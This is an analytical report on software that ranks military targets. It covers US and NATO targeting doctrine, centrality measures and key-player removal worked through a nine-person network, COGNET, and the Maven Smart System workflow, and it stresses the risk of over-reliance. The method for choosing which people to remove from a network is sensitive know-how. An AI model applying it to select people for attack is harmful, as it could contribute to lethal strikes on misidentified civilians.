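# Network-analysis software in military target prioritisation and the risk of over-reliance on its recommendations

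## How militaries choose and rank targets

In military targeting, staff select people, places and equipment to act against, rank them by importance and match each with a means of acting. Since the early 2000s, some of this work has been done with software that stores the links among people and things as a network and scores each entry's position in it. Planners use the scores to help decide whom or what to strike, capture or influence first. A person makes the decision, at least formally, but critics worry that people who are short of time will accept the ranking without checking it. How serious that would be depends partly on what other staff do before and after the software produces the ranking.

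The American targeting manual is the Joint Chiefs of Staff's *Joint Publication 3-60* (2018). A newer edition replaced it in 2024, but outsiders cannot easily read it because opening current joint publications online requires a military access card, according to the Joint Chiefs of Staff's *Joint Doctrine Hierarchy*, a chart from March 2025. The framework seems to have changed little. The Joint Targeting School's *Joint Targeting Staff Course Syllabus* (2026), for a ten-day course that trains US and allied staff, covers the same six phases, target lists and board as the 2018 manual. NATO's equivalent is *Allied Joint Doctrine for Joint Targeting* (2021), known as Edition B. The British government's page for the doctrine, *Allied Joint Doctrine for Joint Targeting* (2017), last updated on 12 November 2021, also carries Edition B.

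### What counts as a target

The Joint Chiefs of Staff define a target as an entity or object that performs a function for the adversary and that a commander is considering for engagement or other action. A bridge can be a target while enemy supply trucks need it to reach the front, but a bridge that only farmers cross falls outside the definition. A radio station can be a target if the enemy passes orders through its transmitter, and a person can be one if he commands an enemy unit or handles its money. "Engagement" includes more than bombing. Staff might jam the radio station, and a commander might prefer to capture the financier or win him over. The law of armed conflict sets a separate test for any attack.

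NATO defines a target more broadly than the United States does, as any area, structure, object, person or group against which a capability can create a physical or psychological effect. The United States formally reserved the right to use its own, narrower definition in coalition operations. Germany objected that Edition B is too narrow because it limits targets to things belonging to an adversary, whereas the previous edition included every actor that the commander's plan addressed. Allies who share a target list can therefore disagree about what belongs on it.

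### The six phases

US staff work through a cycle of six phases:

1. The commander turns political direction into military objectives and issues guidance on which kinds of target come first, what staff must avoid and who may validate targets.
2. Staff develop possible targets, check them and put them in order.
3. Analysts compare the available means, from bombs to jamming and broadcasts, with each target's weak points. They also estimate the effects, including harm to civilians.
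4. The commander approves, rejects or amends the priority list, and planners assign forces to the targets on it.
5. Units plan their missions and carry them out. They have to find the target, fix its location, track it and confirm what it is, and staff check again that it still serves the objectives.
6. Analysts assess what the action achieved, and their findings feed the next round of guidance.

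Assessing whether an attack achieved its purpose can be hard. *Lifting the Fog of Targeting* (Ekelhof, 2018) gives the example of an attack on an airfield that forms part of a campaign to make a government look unable to protect its people. Photographs can show how many aircraft were wrecked, but the change in popular attitude may not be measurable until it shows in behaviour, and even then it is very hard to measure.

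Staff often run several phases of targeting at once. In deliberate targeting, they plan against targets they already know about. In dynamic targeting, they respond to targets that appear or come within reach during the current period of operations, usually 24 hours. The Joint Chiefs of Staff require the same general rigour in both but accept that a target engaged at short notice may be less thoroughly documented.

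### Developing, validating and ranking

Ranking tools are used mostly in phase two, which is among the longest phases. Analysts first divide an adversary's capability into systems, such as air defence, fuel supply and command, then divide each system into components and each component into individual targets. A fuel system has wells, pipelines, pumping stations, refineries and storage tanks. An insurgency has a core leadership, military and political arms, a financial network and any popular support. The Joint Chiefs of Staff write that a single target's real importance "lies in its relationship to other targets within a target system", which is also the premise of network software.

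Analysts judge that importance by estimating a target's criticality and vulnerability. Criticality is how much the target contributes to its system, and it depends on the target's value, its capacity, how long it needs to recover and how soon its loss would be felt. Vulnerability is how easily the target can be harmed, and analysts assess it by considering spare capacity, reserves, dispersion, mobility, countermeasures and physical construction. In the bridge example, cutting the road will change little for weeks if the enemy has a month of fuel stored on the far bank. The attacker must plan to return if engineers can repair the span in five days, and the bridge may hardly matter if a second one stands downstream. A record showing only which places are connected would contain few of these facts.

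Ekelhof notes that studying one target system can take many months and may require expertise that a headquarters lacks. A planner who picks the wrong point to strike in an oil refinery may start a fire that endangers people nearby and permanently wrecks the plant. It is also politically awkward for an alliance to study targets in a country it is at peace with, so it may enter a war with few prepared targets and run out within days or weeks.

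When analysts identify a possible target, they propose it for development and open an electronic folder for the intelligence, planning and legal material on it. Once the folder meets the command's quality standards, the target moves to a list of candidates. Some candidates then go through vetting, in which intelligence agencies check whether the folder correctly describes what the target does. Ekelhof holds that staff should vet every target before nominating it for engagement, because skipping this step could lead to mistaken attacks and breaches of the law. The US Joint Chiefs of Staff make vetting optional, arguing that vetting every target would strain the agencies and draw effort away from the targets most at risk of misidentification. Both positions are reasonable, but optional vetting requires someone to decide in advance which files look doubtful.

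A board or similar body then validates the candidate target by checking that it fits the commander's objectives and guidance and complies with the law and the rules of engagement, which are the commander's orders on when force is allowed. According to Ekelhof, it also considers whether the target is politically or culturally sensitive, whether the underlying analysis is credible, and what would happen if the target were left alone. A validated target goes on the joint target list, or on a restricted list if some limit applies. Mobile phone towers, for example, go on the restricted list because one's own troops may use them as well as the enemy. Hospitals, schools, embassies and other protected places go on a separate no-strike list.

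A force may not attack every target it validates. The land, sea, air and special operations commands, called components, nominate validated targets for a given period, often one day of air operations. Staff merge the nominations into a single draft list in order of priority. If the list holds more targets than the force can engage, they draw a cut line where they expect resources to run out. Moving a target a few places up or down can then decide whether the force attacks it that day. The line is only an estimate, because urgent targets may displace planned ones and planners sometimes engage targets out of order for practical reasons. Staff also cannot treat the entries as independent, since the Joint Chiefs of Staff warn that removing one apparently isolated target can make the whole list ineffective.

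### What the enemy needs and what helps the plan

US doctrine distinguishes two kinds of important target. A high-value target is one the enemy commander needs to complete his mission. A high-payoff target is one whose loss to the enemy would contribute significantly to the success of one's own plan. Staff derive high-payoff targets from the list of high-value ones.

A bridge that an enemy force depends on for supplies is a high-value target. But if the attacking commander plans to cross the same river next week, destroying the bridge would hurt both sides and may have no payoff. The enemy's radio station might be worth silencing on the day of the crossing but worth leaving alone until then, because its traffic gives away the enemy's positions. Data about the enemy can show, at best, what the enemy depends on, while payoff also depends on the attacking commander's intentions, which change.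 A tool that ranks targets by their position in the enemy's network is therefore closer to measuring value than payoff, unless someone has also entered the commander's plan.

### The targeting board

A working group reviews the targets several times before they go to a joint targeting coordination board. According to Ekelhof, a NATO board typically includes the commander, representatives of the components and of the participating nations, and advisers on law, politics, information operations and electronic warfare. The chief targeteer (the senior targeting specialist), the legal adviser and the director of operations brief the commander, who approves each target, rejects it or suspends it, for instance because the intelligence is insufficient.

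Choosing and ranking targets often requires trade-offs between legitimate interests. The air component may want to use its aircraft against radars while the land component wants artillery destroyed in front of its troops, and the cut line means that one of them must wait. Intelligence officers may object that an attack would close a useful source. Planners may want an airfield disabled but not destroyed because their own side will need it later in the campaign. Legal and political advisers raise expected civilian harm and the limits that individual governments place on their forces. Allies also differ over who must review a target before it is validated. NATO requires review by a gender adviser, but the United States declined to adopt this rule and requires intelligence, operations and legal review.

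The Joint Targeting School gives its students seven hours to prepare a briefing for a mock board. Real headquarters have recently worked much faster. *Modern Targeting in European Militaries*, from the British defence think tank RUSI, cites reports of nearly 900 strikes in the first 12 hours of the US and Israeli campaign against Iran that began on 28 February 2026, with hundreds more each day for five weeks. Strikes on that scale draw on targets that staff have prepared beforehand and on data accumulated over decades. One European general told RUSI's researchers of a wish to identify 3,000 targets a day. No board could discuss each target individually at that rate, which is one every 29 seconds around the clock.

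### Networks as a targeting tool

Network analysis offered a way to handle some of this material before the volumes grew so large. It represents the world as nodes, which are people, places or objects, and ties, which are recorded relations between two nodes, such as kinship, a payment, a phone call or a shared address. Mayer and Weber, in *Targeting from a Distance*, trace the method to the social psychology and anthropology of the early twentieth century, when some of its pioneers hoped to help small groups understand and govern themselves. Analysts pay more attention to a person's connections than to individual traits. They try to infer from the pattern of ties who leads, who links separate groups and who is at the edge, often using centrality scores, which describe a node's position in the network.

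The attacks of 11 September 2001 led to the use of network analysis in American targeting. Critics blamed the intelligence services for failing to "connect the dots", and in 2002 the analyst Valdis Krebs argued that researchers could map terrorist networks from public sources. In Iraq and Afghanistan, US forces then fought insurgents who wore no uniform and had no published chain of command. In 2006 the US counter-insurgency field manual recommended social network analysis, and accounts of Saddam Hussein's capture credited a map of his social relations. The discovery of Osama bin Laden through his couriers in 2011 added to the method's standing. Both men were already at the top of the list, and the links helped pursuers find them, so these cases don't show that the method can identify which of several hundred little-known people matters most.

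The field manual also describes the social network for an insurgency as "a picture of the population, how it is put together". Patrols were to gather local knowledge, and analysts could draw a tie between two people because they had taken part in the same activity or held similar positions. The charts therefore included many people who were not insurgents, and some ties were inferences rather than observed contacts. From 2007 to 2014 the US Army's Human Terrain System sent social scientists and other staff to collect such information in war zones, and its handbook listed network-analysis programs among their tools. The programme struggled to recruit qualified people. According to Mayer and Weber, the work then shifted from interviewing people on the spot towards analysing data from a distance. In 2016 the software company Palantir, whose Maven Smart System US forces now use to manage targeting,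 won a $222 million contract to bring together intelligence for US special operations forces.

By 2018 the idea had moved beyond counter-insurgency. The Joint Chiefs of Staff included social network analysis in their general targeting manual and described how an attack on a node changes the network, which in turn alters the conditions around it. In their hypothetical example, a run of lethal strikes demoralises the surviving fighters and may lead to mass surrender or defection. They place the method in phase three, which is a little odd, since a ranking of people would seem most useful earlier, while staff are deciding who goes on the list.

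### Advice and autonomous weapons

Software of this kind is a decision-support system, which informs or recommends while a person formally decides. An autonomous weapon, once someone has activated it, selects and attacks targets without a further human decision. Ekelhof describes the Phalanx gun on warships, the Patriot missile battery and Israel's Iron Dome, which can all search for, evaluate and engage incoming threats on their own. A program called DCiDE, by contrast, only estimates collateral damage. The distinction does not depend on technical sophistication, since a simple device can fire by itself and a very complex model may only sort a list.

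Ekelhof mainly argues that the debate about autonomous weapons has concentrated on phase five, when a weapon is launched, although people select targets well before then. Political leaders approve broad sets of targets before the cycle starts, and staff narrow them down in phase two. Intelligence personnel do perhaps 85 to 90 per cent of all targeting work, by her estimate, and the new software has mostly appeared in their branch. She thinks that even when a person approves every strike, the software could either strengthen human control by providing better information or, if adopted carelessly, lead to an unacceptable loss of it.

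In US doctrine, the Joint Chiefs of Staff expect planners in phase five of the targeting cycle to receive the phase-two analysis that tied a target to a desired effect, so that they can adjust the mission or raise a doubt. If a target was listed because of its score, those planners need to know what the score measured and which records went into it.

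## How software turns a network into a ranking

Network-analysis software starts from a table with a row and a column for every node. A 1 in a cell means someone has recorded a tie between the two nodes, and a 0 means nobody has. The program can calculate several scores for each node from this table alone and sort the nodes by any of them. The scores measure different kinds of importance and often produce different orderings, so the ranking depends partly on which score the analyst picks.

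*JP 3-25* (2016), the Joint Chiefs of Staff manual on threat networks, names four such scores: degree, closeness, betweenness and eigenvector centrality. They can be worked out by hand for a network of nine people. A, B, C and D all know one another, and so do E, F, G and H. The ninth person, X, knows only D and E, and no other tie joins the two groups.

### Four measures of position

Degree is a count of a node's ties.

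degree(v) = number of nodes tied to v

D and E each have 4 ties, the other members of the two groups have 3, and X has 2. A high degree may mean that someone is active or well known, or only that analysts have watched that person more closely.

Closeness depends on distance, which is the smallest number of ties on any route between two nodes. If n is the number of nodes and d(v, u) is the distance from v to u, then

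closeness(v) = (n − 1) ÷ (sum of d(v, u) over all other nodes u)

Someone who knows everybody scores 1. X is one step from D and E and two steps from the other six people, so the distances add up to 14 and the score is 8 ÷ 14, or 0.57. The measure indicates how quickly news could spread from a person to everyone else if it always took the shortest route.

Betweenness indicates how often a node lies on the shortest routes between other people.

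betweenness(v) = sum, over all pairs s and t, of (shortest routes from s to t through v) ÷ (all shortest routes from s to t)

X scores 16 because the only shortest route between the two people in each of the 4 × 4 = 16 cross-group pairs runs through X. D scores 15 because it lies between A, B and C on one side and X, E, F, G and H on the other, which makes 3 × 5 = 15 pairs. E also scores 15, and the other six score 0.

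Eigenvector centrality gives a node credit for having important neighbours.

score(v) = (1 ÷ λ) × (sum of the scores of v's neighbours)

The definition is circular, but a computer can solve it by repetition. It gives everyone a score of 1, replaces each score with the sum of the neighbours' scores, shrinks all the scores by the same factor and repeats until they settle. The constant λ (the table's largest eigenvalue) is the factor by which the scores would otherwise eventually grow each round. PageRank, which Google developed to rank web pages, is a similar method. Mackenzie Gage and Adam Jonas, writing in the Marine Corps Gazette (2025), show PageRank applied to 5,793 vessels suspected of illegal fishing and 26,051 meetings between them at sea.

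| Person | Degree | Closeness | Betweenness | Eigenvector (highest = 1) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| X | 2 | 0.57 | 16 | 0.63 |
| D and E | 4 | 0.53 | 15 | 1.00 |
| A, B, C, F, G and H | 3 | 0.40 | 0 | 0.85 |

X ranks first on two measures and last on the other two, and all four calculations are correct. X looks important to a commander who wants to interrupt messages between the groups, but D and E are better places to start for someone who wants to learn about the groups' members. The table also doesn't show who X is. X could be a courier, or a landlord who rents separate rooms to D and E.

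### Which set to remove

A ranking of individuals does not show which two or three people matter most together. Stephen Borgatti, an American network researcher, called this the key-player problem. In one version, the analyst looks for the set of nodes whose removal would most fragment the network. In another, the analyst looks for the set best placed to reach everyone else, which would suit a commander who wants to spread a message. A simple measure of fragmentation is

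F = 1 − (sum of s(s − 1) over all the pieces) ÷ (m(m − 1))

Here m is the number of nodes left after the removal, and s is the number of nodes in each connected piece. F is the share of the remaining pairs of nodes that can no longer reach each other by any route. It runs from 0, when all nodes are still connected, to 1, when every node is isolated.

Removing X leaves eight people, who form 28 pairs, and disconnects 16 of them, so F is 0.57. Removing D disconnects 15 of 28, or 0.54, so X is the best single choice. An analyst who can remove two people might take X and D from the top of the betweenness list, but that would disconnect only 12 of the 21 remaining pairs, which is again 0.57. Removing D and E disconnects 15 of 21, or 0.71, and leaves X isolated. The best two people to remove do not include X because removing X and removing D disconnect mostly the same pairs.

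A network of nine people has only 36 pairs to compare, but a network of 500 has about 255 billion possible sets of five. Programs therefore usually start with a trial set, swap members in and out, and stop when no swap improves the result. The answer is usually good but may not be the best. It is also based only on the network as recorded at one moment, and members of a real organisation may form new ties after a loss.

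### One missing tie

Suppose A and H also know each other, but nobody has recorded it. With that tie added, most of the shortest routes between the groups run through A and H. X's betweenness falls from 16 to 3, and X drops to fifth place, behind A and H, which rise from 0 to 9 each, and D and E, with 4 each.

The key-player result changes even more. Removing X no longer cuts anyone off, nor does removing any other single person. Removing D and E, previously the best pair, now isolates only X and leaves the other six connected, so F falls from 0.71 to 0.29. Degree barely changes, since A and H each go from 3 ties to 4.

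The example is extreme because X was important only as the sole bridge. In a network with many routes between its parts, one unrecorded tie would usually matter less. But analysts who rank by betweenness are looking for such bridges, and overlooking one acquaintance is enough to make someone look like the only bridge when they are not. The U.S. Army's *Network Engagement* (2017) warns that a link may exist even if the analyst has not seen it.

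### What US manuals tell staffs to compute

The U.S. Army's *Insurgencies and Countering Insurgencies* (2014), which succeeded the 2006 counter-insurgency manual, directs staffs to degree and betweenness. According to the 2014 manual, a person with many ties is "either prominent or influential", and one with high betweenness has great influence over what flows through the network. These readings go beyond what the formulas measure, since X has the highest betweenness of the nine whether or not D and E ever pass anything along.

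The manual gives more careful guidance on people at the edge of the network, who often receive very low scores. They may gather resources or have contacts outside the group, in networks that nobody has mapped yet, so the U.S. Army considers them valuable sources of fresh information. A low score can mean only that analysts don't yet know about a person's other connections.

Staffs are also to calculate density, which is the number of recorded ties divided by the number possible. The nine-person network has 14 of 36 possible ties, a density of 0.39, while each group of four has all six possible ties, a density of 1. The two Army manuals contradict each other on how density affects disruption. In 2014 the Army wrote that dense groups were the most dangerous but also the easiest to disrupt, because capturing one or a few well-connected members would degrade them. In 2017 it wrote that density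 makes a network harder to disrupt.

The later manual seems right, at least about structure. If A is captured, B, C and D still know one another. The earlier passage seems to confuse density with centralisation. In a group of four connected only through its leader, three of the six possible ties exist, and the other three members lose all contact with one another when the leader goes.

The 2017 manual also covers networks that mix people with phones, places, events and organisations. The U.S. Army sets out four steps:

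1. Analysts draw a diagram for each report. They avoid linking people directly and instead record what connects them, such as a meeting or a shared resource. Solid lines show known links and dashed lines show suspected ones.
2. They merge the diagrams into one large network.
3. Software such as ORA or UCINET extracts a network containing only people. If two people both have a link to the same event, the program ties them directly to each other.
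4. Analysts calculate centrality and pick out nodes for "collection, removal, manipulation, or further analysis".

The third step makes the ranking possible, since the usual centrality measures are hard to interpret when some nodes are people and others are telephones. But it also creates ties that nobody observed, because it links everyone who attended the same event. It is reasonable to infer that three people at a bomb-making session know one another, but for 40 people at a wedding the same rule produces 780 ties and gives every guest a degree of at least 39. Analysts can limit the problem by giving large gatherings less weight or by requiring that two people share several events. They also have to decide how to treat the dashed lines, because the basic formulas count a suspected tie the same as a known one.

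The Army illustrates the method with Sultan al Atassi, who owns a machine shop and has the highest betweenness in a network that makes improvised weapons. It concludes that "targeting him will yield significant disruption", then adds that how much depends on how well the staff know the network's true activities. The machine shop is arguably better evidence than the score, since it shows what he contributes. A high score can also be a reason to leave someone in place. In the same example, a police lieutenant links the insurgents to the government side, and the Army suggests that working through him may be the most effective course.

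In *JP 3-25*, the Joint Chiefs of Staff make more modest claims for the four measures. They write that choosing a key node is "largely influenced by subjective judgment" and that centrality may help. Gage and Jonas argue in the *Marine Corps Gazette* that staffs use such methods too little, and that without them staffs choose key people by subjective means that may be very inaccurate.

They count about twenty US and NATO publications that adopted elements of network analysis within a decade, including a 2023 edition of the joint manual, but fewer than ten instructors in advanced methods for the whole US joint force. In one of their case studies, a fictional one based on real applications, civil affairs teams begin mapping networks after 40 hours of training. Jonas works for a contractor that supports the Army's network-engagement training team, so he has an interest in the case for more training.

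### Causal models of target systems

Centrality treats all ties alike and does not show which parts of a network depend on which others. Planners who study an air force or a fuel supply need to know which capabilities would fail if a given part failed. Australia's defence science organisation built a tool for this, called COGNET. *The Centre of Gravity Network Effects Tool* (Falzon and Priest, 2004) describes how it works.

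In Australian doctrine, a centre of gravity is the characteristic, capability or place from which a force draws its freedom of action, strength or will to fight. A COGNET model has the centre of gravity at the top, the capabilities that sustain it below, and physical requirements such as fuel and aircraft at the bottom. Arrows run upwards from each requirement to whatever depends on it. Each node has several possible states, such as strong, degraded or unavailable.

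The model is a Bayesian network, which is a diagram of arrows without loops in which each node has a table of probabilities. The table gives the chance of each state for every combination of states among the node's parents, meaning the nodes with arrows pointing to it. Multiplying the relevant entries gives the probability of any complete set of states:

P(all states) = product, over all nodes, of P(state of the node | states of its parents)

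The planners had no suitable historical data, so experts estimated these probabilities. A two-state node with six two-state parents needs 64 probabilities. COGNET reduces the work by letting the expert consider each parent separately and weight it by relative importance. The expert supplies 12 probabilities and six weights, and the program fills in the table.

To rank possible targets, the program first sets all the bottom nodes to their strongest state and calculates B, the probability that the centre of gravity is at full strength. It then sets one bottom node to its weakest state, recalculates the probability, now called N, restores the node and moves on to the next.

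impact = (B − N) ÷ B × 100

An invented case shows how much the weights matter. Suppose an air force's ability to fly missions depends on fuel and pilots, and has a 0.9 chance of being strong when both are available. Considered separately, losing the fuel would reduce that chance to 0.1 and losing the pilots would reduce it to 0.3. If an expert gives fuel twice the weight of pilots, a weighted average puts the impact of losing fuel at 59 per cent and of losing pilots at 22 per cent. If the expert reverses the weights, fuel falls to 30 per cent and pilots rise to 44 per cent, which puts pilots at the top of the list even though nothing about the enemy has changed.

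In Falzon and Priest's example from a planning course, students modelled an enemy about to invade an island. Fuel was one of the high-impact nodes because many paths led from it to the centre of gravity, while low-impact nodes typically had only one. COGNET can also test combinations of nodes. If fighter aircraft and fighter pilots both rank near the top, attacking both may achieve no more than attacking either, since each is useless without the other. The nine-person network had the same problem with X and D.

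When planners do not know the state of a node, the program divides the probability equally among its possible states, so a node with two states gets 50% for each. A fuel depot they know nothing about then looks the same as one for which they have good evidence of an even chance of working. Falzon and Priest suggested adding an explicit "unknown" state.

Before running the full analysis, planners compare each part's results with their own judgement and adjust the weights or probabilities until they are satisfied. Falzon and Priest describe this as an informal check guided by the modeller's intuition. The check should catch blunders, such as a model in which ground-based radar matters far more than fuel. But because the ranking has been adjusted to fit the planners' judgement, it is not independent evidence that their judgement was right.

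The model also assumes that damage at the bottom affects everything that depends on it higher up, as Falzon states in *Using Bayesian network analysis to support centre of gravity analysis* (2006). Instructors and students tried the tool in week-long exercises, and Falzon and Priest found that it reminded them to connect their plans to their analysis of the enemy. The exercises could not show whether its rankings would be reliable in a war. COGNET's main advantage over a centrality score is probably that planners must write down their assumptions, so colleagues can dispute them.

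### Adding value by hand

Military staffs have long scored targets without using a network. In CARVER, a method from the Second World War, analysts rate a target on six criteria, including how critical and accessible it is and how quickly the enemy could replace it. In *Targeting the unknown* (2023), Rufas, a Spanish officer at a NATO-accredited centre for countering improvised bombs, objects that the ratings are subjective and poorly defined, so different analysts can reach widely different results. Rufas presents a replacement with fifteen criteria, each scored from 1 to 5. Clearer definitions might make the results more consistent, but adding criteria alone would not.

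Other methods combine hand-assigned weights with network position. *An Application of Social Network Analysis on Military Strategy* (Furman, 2015) ranked whole systems by centrality and weights that changed with the phase of the war. Furman was concerned with Iraq in 2003, where US forces attacked systems with both military and civilian uses and then struggled to restore basic services. With such weights, a power network might rank high during the main fighting and low once the attacker has to govern the country.

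Eze, Ali and colleagues (2026), in *Towards Efficient Attack Tree Generation from Attack Graphs for Unobservable Target Analysis*, tested how much each ingredient contributes. They were working on building security, and their program guesses which room an intruder is heading for after the cameras lose sight of him. It scores each location as follows:

R(v) = 0.2 × degree + 0.3 × closeness + 0.5 × strategic value

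Degree, closeness and strategic value are each scored from 0 to 1. The defender enters the strategic value by hand, and the weights can be changed. In the paper's example, a location with a degree score of 0.9, closeness of 0.2 and strategic value of 0.1 gets a combined score of 0.29. Another, with scores of 0.1, 0.3 and 1.0, gets 0.61 and ranks higher despite its poor connections.

The researchers then ran an ablation, removing parts of the formula to see which ones mattered. They used a simulated industrial site with 42 locations and five break-ins, each with a target the program did not know. The last column of the table is the average of 1 divided by the true target's rank, so a method that always ranked the target first would score 1.

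| Ranking based on | True target ranked first | True target in top three | Average of 1 ÷ rank |
|---|---|---|---|
| Degree | 0 of 5 | 1 of 5 | 0.25 |
| Closeness | 0 of 5 | 0 of 5 | 0.16 |
| Degree and closeness | 0 of 5 | 1 of 5 | 0.23 |
| Strategic value | 1 of 5 | 4 of 5 | 0.48 |
| All three | 1 of 5 | 4 of 5 | 0.48 |
| Random order (expected) | 0.5 of 5 | 1.5 of 5 | 0.29 |

Ranking by centrality alone did slightly worse than a random order, and adding centrality to strategic value did not improve the results. Eze and colleagues keep the centrality terms because these may help when values are tied or badly estimated, but they acknowledge that their results do not establish a consistent benefit. In a second network, of household and office devices, about 90 per cent connected through one gateway. The formula selected that gateway as the likely target wherever the intrusion began.

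The researchers call the ranking test a proof of concept, and its five scenarios cannot support a stronger claim. They also set both the strategic values and the intruders' targets, which probably favoured strategic value. The test did not include betweenness, and guessing an intruder's aim is a different task from deciding what to strike. Still, a military tool that adds a hand-assigned value to a position score could have the same weakness, with most of the ranking coming from the numbers people typed in.

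Small changes in those numbers can also change the ranking. On the simulated site, the main server room had a value of 0.95 and the executive office 0.90, and their final scores in the first scenario were 0.50 and 0.49. When Eze and colleagues randomly changed every location's value by up to 10 per cent, the original top choice stayed first in 58 per cent of trials. With changes of up to 30 per cent, it stayed first in 24 per cent.

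## Which decisions the software takes over and which stay with people

Military writers call a ranking semi-automated when people type in the values and a program sorts them, but the word covers very different divisions of work. Finlayson, Hoyle and colleagues, in *Making An Impact*, define semi-autonomy as "the combination of human and machine actions", typically coordinated by a computer system. A spreadsheet that sorts a column fits that definition, and so does a system that finds tanks in satellite images and suggests which rocket launcher should fire at them. The term becomes exact only when one specifies who or what does each of six jobs:

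1. Gathering: collecting the reports, images and records.
2. Linking: deciding that two records belong together or that two people have a tie.
3. Scoring: giving each candidate a number or grade.
4. Sorting: putting the candidates in order.
5. Nominating: proposing a candidate for a target list.
6. Deciding: approving, rejecting or postponing it.

### Ranking by values that people entered

Christopher Ieva, a US Marine Corps major, made an early proposal of this kind in his master's thesis at the Naval Postgraduate School, *The Holistic Targeting (HOT) Methodology as the Means to Improve Information Operations* (2008). He recommended Palantir's software, then mainly a tool for intelligence analysts, as a "semi-automated means" of developing and prioritising targets. Information operations combine electronic warfare, computer network operations, psychological operations, deception and operational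 secrecy. Planners find targets for these operations hard to rank because the intended effect is often a change in what someone believes, and they have no equivalent of the munitions tables used to predict damage to a bridge.

In Ieva's scheme, analysts keep the target folders in Palantir, fill in each target's properties and history, and connect the folders to form a network. Ieva lists five ways of ranking what is in it:

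- **Assigned value.** Planners give each target an overall value, and the program searches and lists targets by that value.
- **Accessibility.** Planners enter how easily they could reach each target, and the program searches on that.
- **Any stored value.** Planners can add other grades to suit the commander's guidance, such as low, medium or high legitimacy, and search on several at once.
- **Closeness to a given target.** The program finds everything directly tied to a chosen target, then everything one tie further out, and so on.
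- **Whole-network analysis.** The program displays targets as parts of a network, so that planners can act against the network as a whole. Ieva does not name a formula for this, such as betweenness.

The first three methods are database searches that don't use the ties between targets. People supply every value, and Ieva calls the legitimacy grade subjective. The program does more in the fourth method, where it counts steps through the network, but analysts recorded the ties it follows.

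Ieva's sample network has six entries and seven ties. A boss has two employees and an acquaintance, the acquaintance owns a computer, and the boss and the acquaintance live in the same city. If a planner ranks the entries by closeness to the computer, the acquaintance comes first at one step, followed by the boss and the city at two and the employees at three. This order does not depend on whether the boss has ever used the computer.

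Ieva then adds an attack that blocks the computer from 4 to 5 a.m. The planner draws a line from the attack's effect to the computer and another to its owner, who will also be unable to use it. The program displays both lines on a graph and a timeline, but the planner has to work out that the owner would be affected. In this version of semi-automation, people do the linking, scoring, nominating and deciding, while the program stores the records, counts ties and sorts. Ieva acknowledges that such programs "are only as good as the operator".

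### Checks that Ieva left to planners

Ieva expected planners to think further before acting on a sorted list, and the thesis sets out four exercises for questioning a proposed action. In Devil's Advocate, planners imagine that the action has failed and work out how, including how the enemy might respond. In Weak Actor, they suppose they lack the power to act and look for other people or events that could bring about the same result. In Crystal Ball, they ignore constraints and reconsider options they had ruled out. In Ball and Chain, they trace what else the target is connected to and what unintended effects might follow. Network software is most obviously useful in this last exercise.

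Ieva applies them to a plan to capture the most wanted man on a list. Planners guess that he would be least guarded at a relative's house, but they do not know when he visits, and watching the house might give the plan away. Among his connections, they find people they could use to make him move. So although a list sorted by value would correctly put him first, they begin with a deception against his network and capture him once he is on the road.

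Experienced planners may need such exercises too, because their expertise may fail when a situation only looks familiar. Ieva cites a chess study in which grandmasters recalled real positions almost perfectly but did no better than average players when the pieces were placed at random.

The software could also help analysts compare competing hypotheses. It did not publish an analyst's work until told to, kept a history of changes, and could save several versions of a network with different data. An analyst who was unsure whether A and H knew each other in the nine-person network could save one version with the tie and one without, and would see X lose first place, but only if someone thought to make the second version.

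Ieva also wanted analysts to record signs of failure and unclear signs, because the usual measures of effectiveness covered only signs of success. A close photograph of the toppling of Saddam Hussein's statue in Baghdad shows a jubilant crowd, but one taken from further away shows that the crowd was small and isolated. An analyst who had seen only the close photograph might have entered far too high a value for popular support.

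The thesis offers no evidence that any of this improves target lists. Ieva calls the lack of a "quantifiable proof of concept" its main weakness and suggests ways to get one. Staff could compare the method with others during an exercise. Researchers could also build a "virtual village" they know everything about, give participants only partial intelligence on it, and compare the participants' solutions with the complete information.

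### Software that scores, proposes and summarises

The software takes over scoring when it calculates each person's centrality, as in the U.S. Army's 2017 method. People still choose the measure, such as betweenness, but nobody has to judge how important each individual is. The software also takes over some linking when it connects everyone who attended the same event. Planners who doubt a value entered by hand can ask the colleague who entered it. If they doubt a betweenness score, they can recalculate it, but no colleague can explain why that person deserved it.

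Software can also take over part of nomination. OODA Loop's *AI Warfare Becomes Real for US Military With Project Maven* (2024) describes a 2020 army exercise in North Carolina in which a program scanned satellite images and proposed a decommissioned tank as a target. Soldiers confirmed the choice, and the system sent a message to a rocket launcher. The soldiers were also studying satellite images themselves, so they had some chance of noticing a vehicle that the program missed. A team that uses such a program because it has too many images to look at will mostly see what the program selects.

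Language models, which generate and summarise text, affect an earlier stage. IMPACT, a tool from Finlayson and colleagues at the Dutch research organisation TNO, helps plan information activities. One program sorts incoming messages into categories such as political, military and economic. A chatbot searches long intelligence documents and helps planners pick out the most important information for the mission. Planners map the actors and likely effects, a filter narrows the possible actions by criteria such as preparation time and audience, and the commander decides.

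Finlayson and colleagues argue that "selection and prioritisation should remain a human-centred task". Their own design makes this difficult, because a chatbot that picks which passages a planner reads first does some of the selecting before the planner begins to judge. The TNO team demonstrated the tool on a fictional crisis and described it as a work in progress, so the demonstration does not show whether planners using it make better choices.

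### The Maven Smart System step by step

The Maven Smart System combines most of these functions. It grew out of Project Maven, which the Pentagon founded in 2017 and first used to find objects in drone video. Google withdrew from the project in 2018 after employees protested, and Palantir became the main contractor. *What Is Maven Smart System, and What Does It Do?*, a 2026 analysis by the Washington think tank CSIS, puts the number of users at more than 20,000 in May 2025. CSIS estimates that the system had about 80,000 users a year later, based on Palantir's claim that the number doubles every six months.

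Public demonstrations and descriptions of the system suggest the following sequence:

1. **Gathering.** The system brings drone video, satellite images, radar, intercepted signals and documents together on one map. The version used by Central Command, the US headquarters for the Middle East, drew on 179 data sources in 2024.
2. **Detecting.** Computer-vision programs, which recognise objects in images, mark possible targets with a yellow box. Analysts review the labels.
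3. **Nominating.** A user moves a detection into the targeting workflow. Truthdig's *Palantir’s ‘Workflow’ of AI-Directed Death* quotes the Pentagon's AI chief demonstrating how: "left click, right click, left click".
4. **Reviewing.** The target appears on a board whose columns represent stages of the process, and it moves from left to right, according to *Kill Chain*, a 2026 essay on the history of targeting.
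5. **Matching.** An algorithm ranks the available aircraft or other means of attack. The user compares them by time to strike, distance and fuel, and chooses one.
6. **Approving.** Depending on who the user is, the system sends the package to an officer for approval or moves it on to execution. Rozouvan, in *Palantir streamlining software and personnel role towards automated targeting*, reports that some parts can run automatically, so that a person approves the target and the system then connects sensor to weapon.
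7. **Assessing.** Users watch the result and record the damage. Klare (2026), in *AI Plays Major Role in the War on Iran*, writes that the system can review damage reports and produce new target lists automatically.

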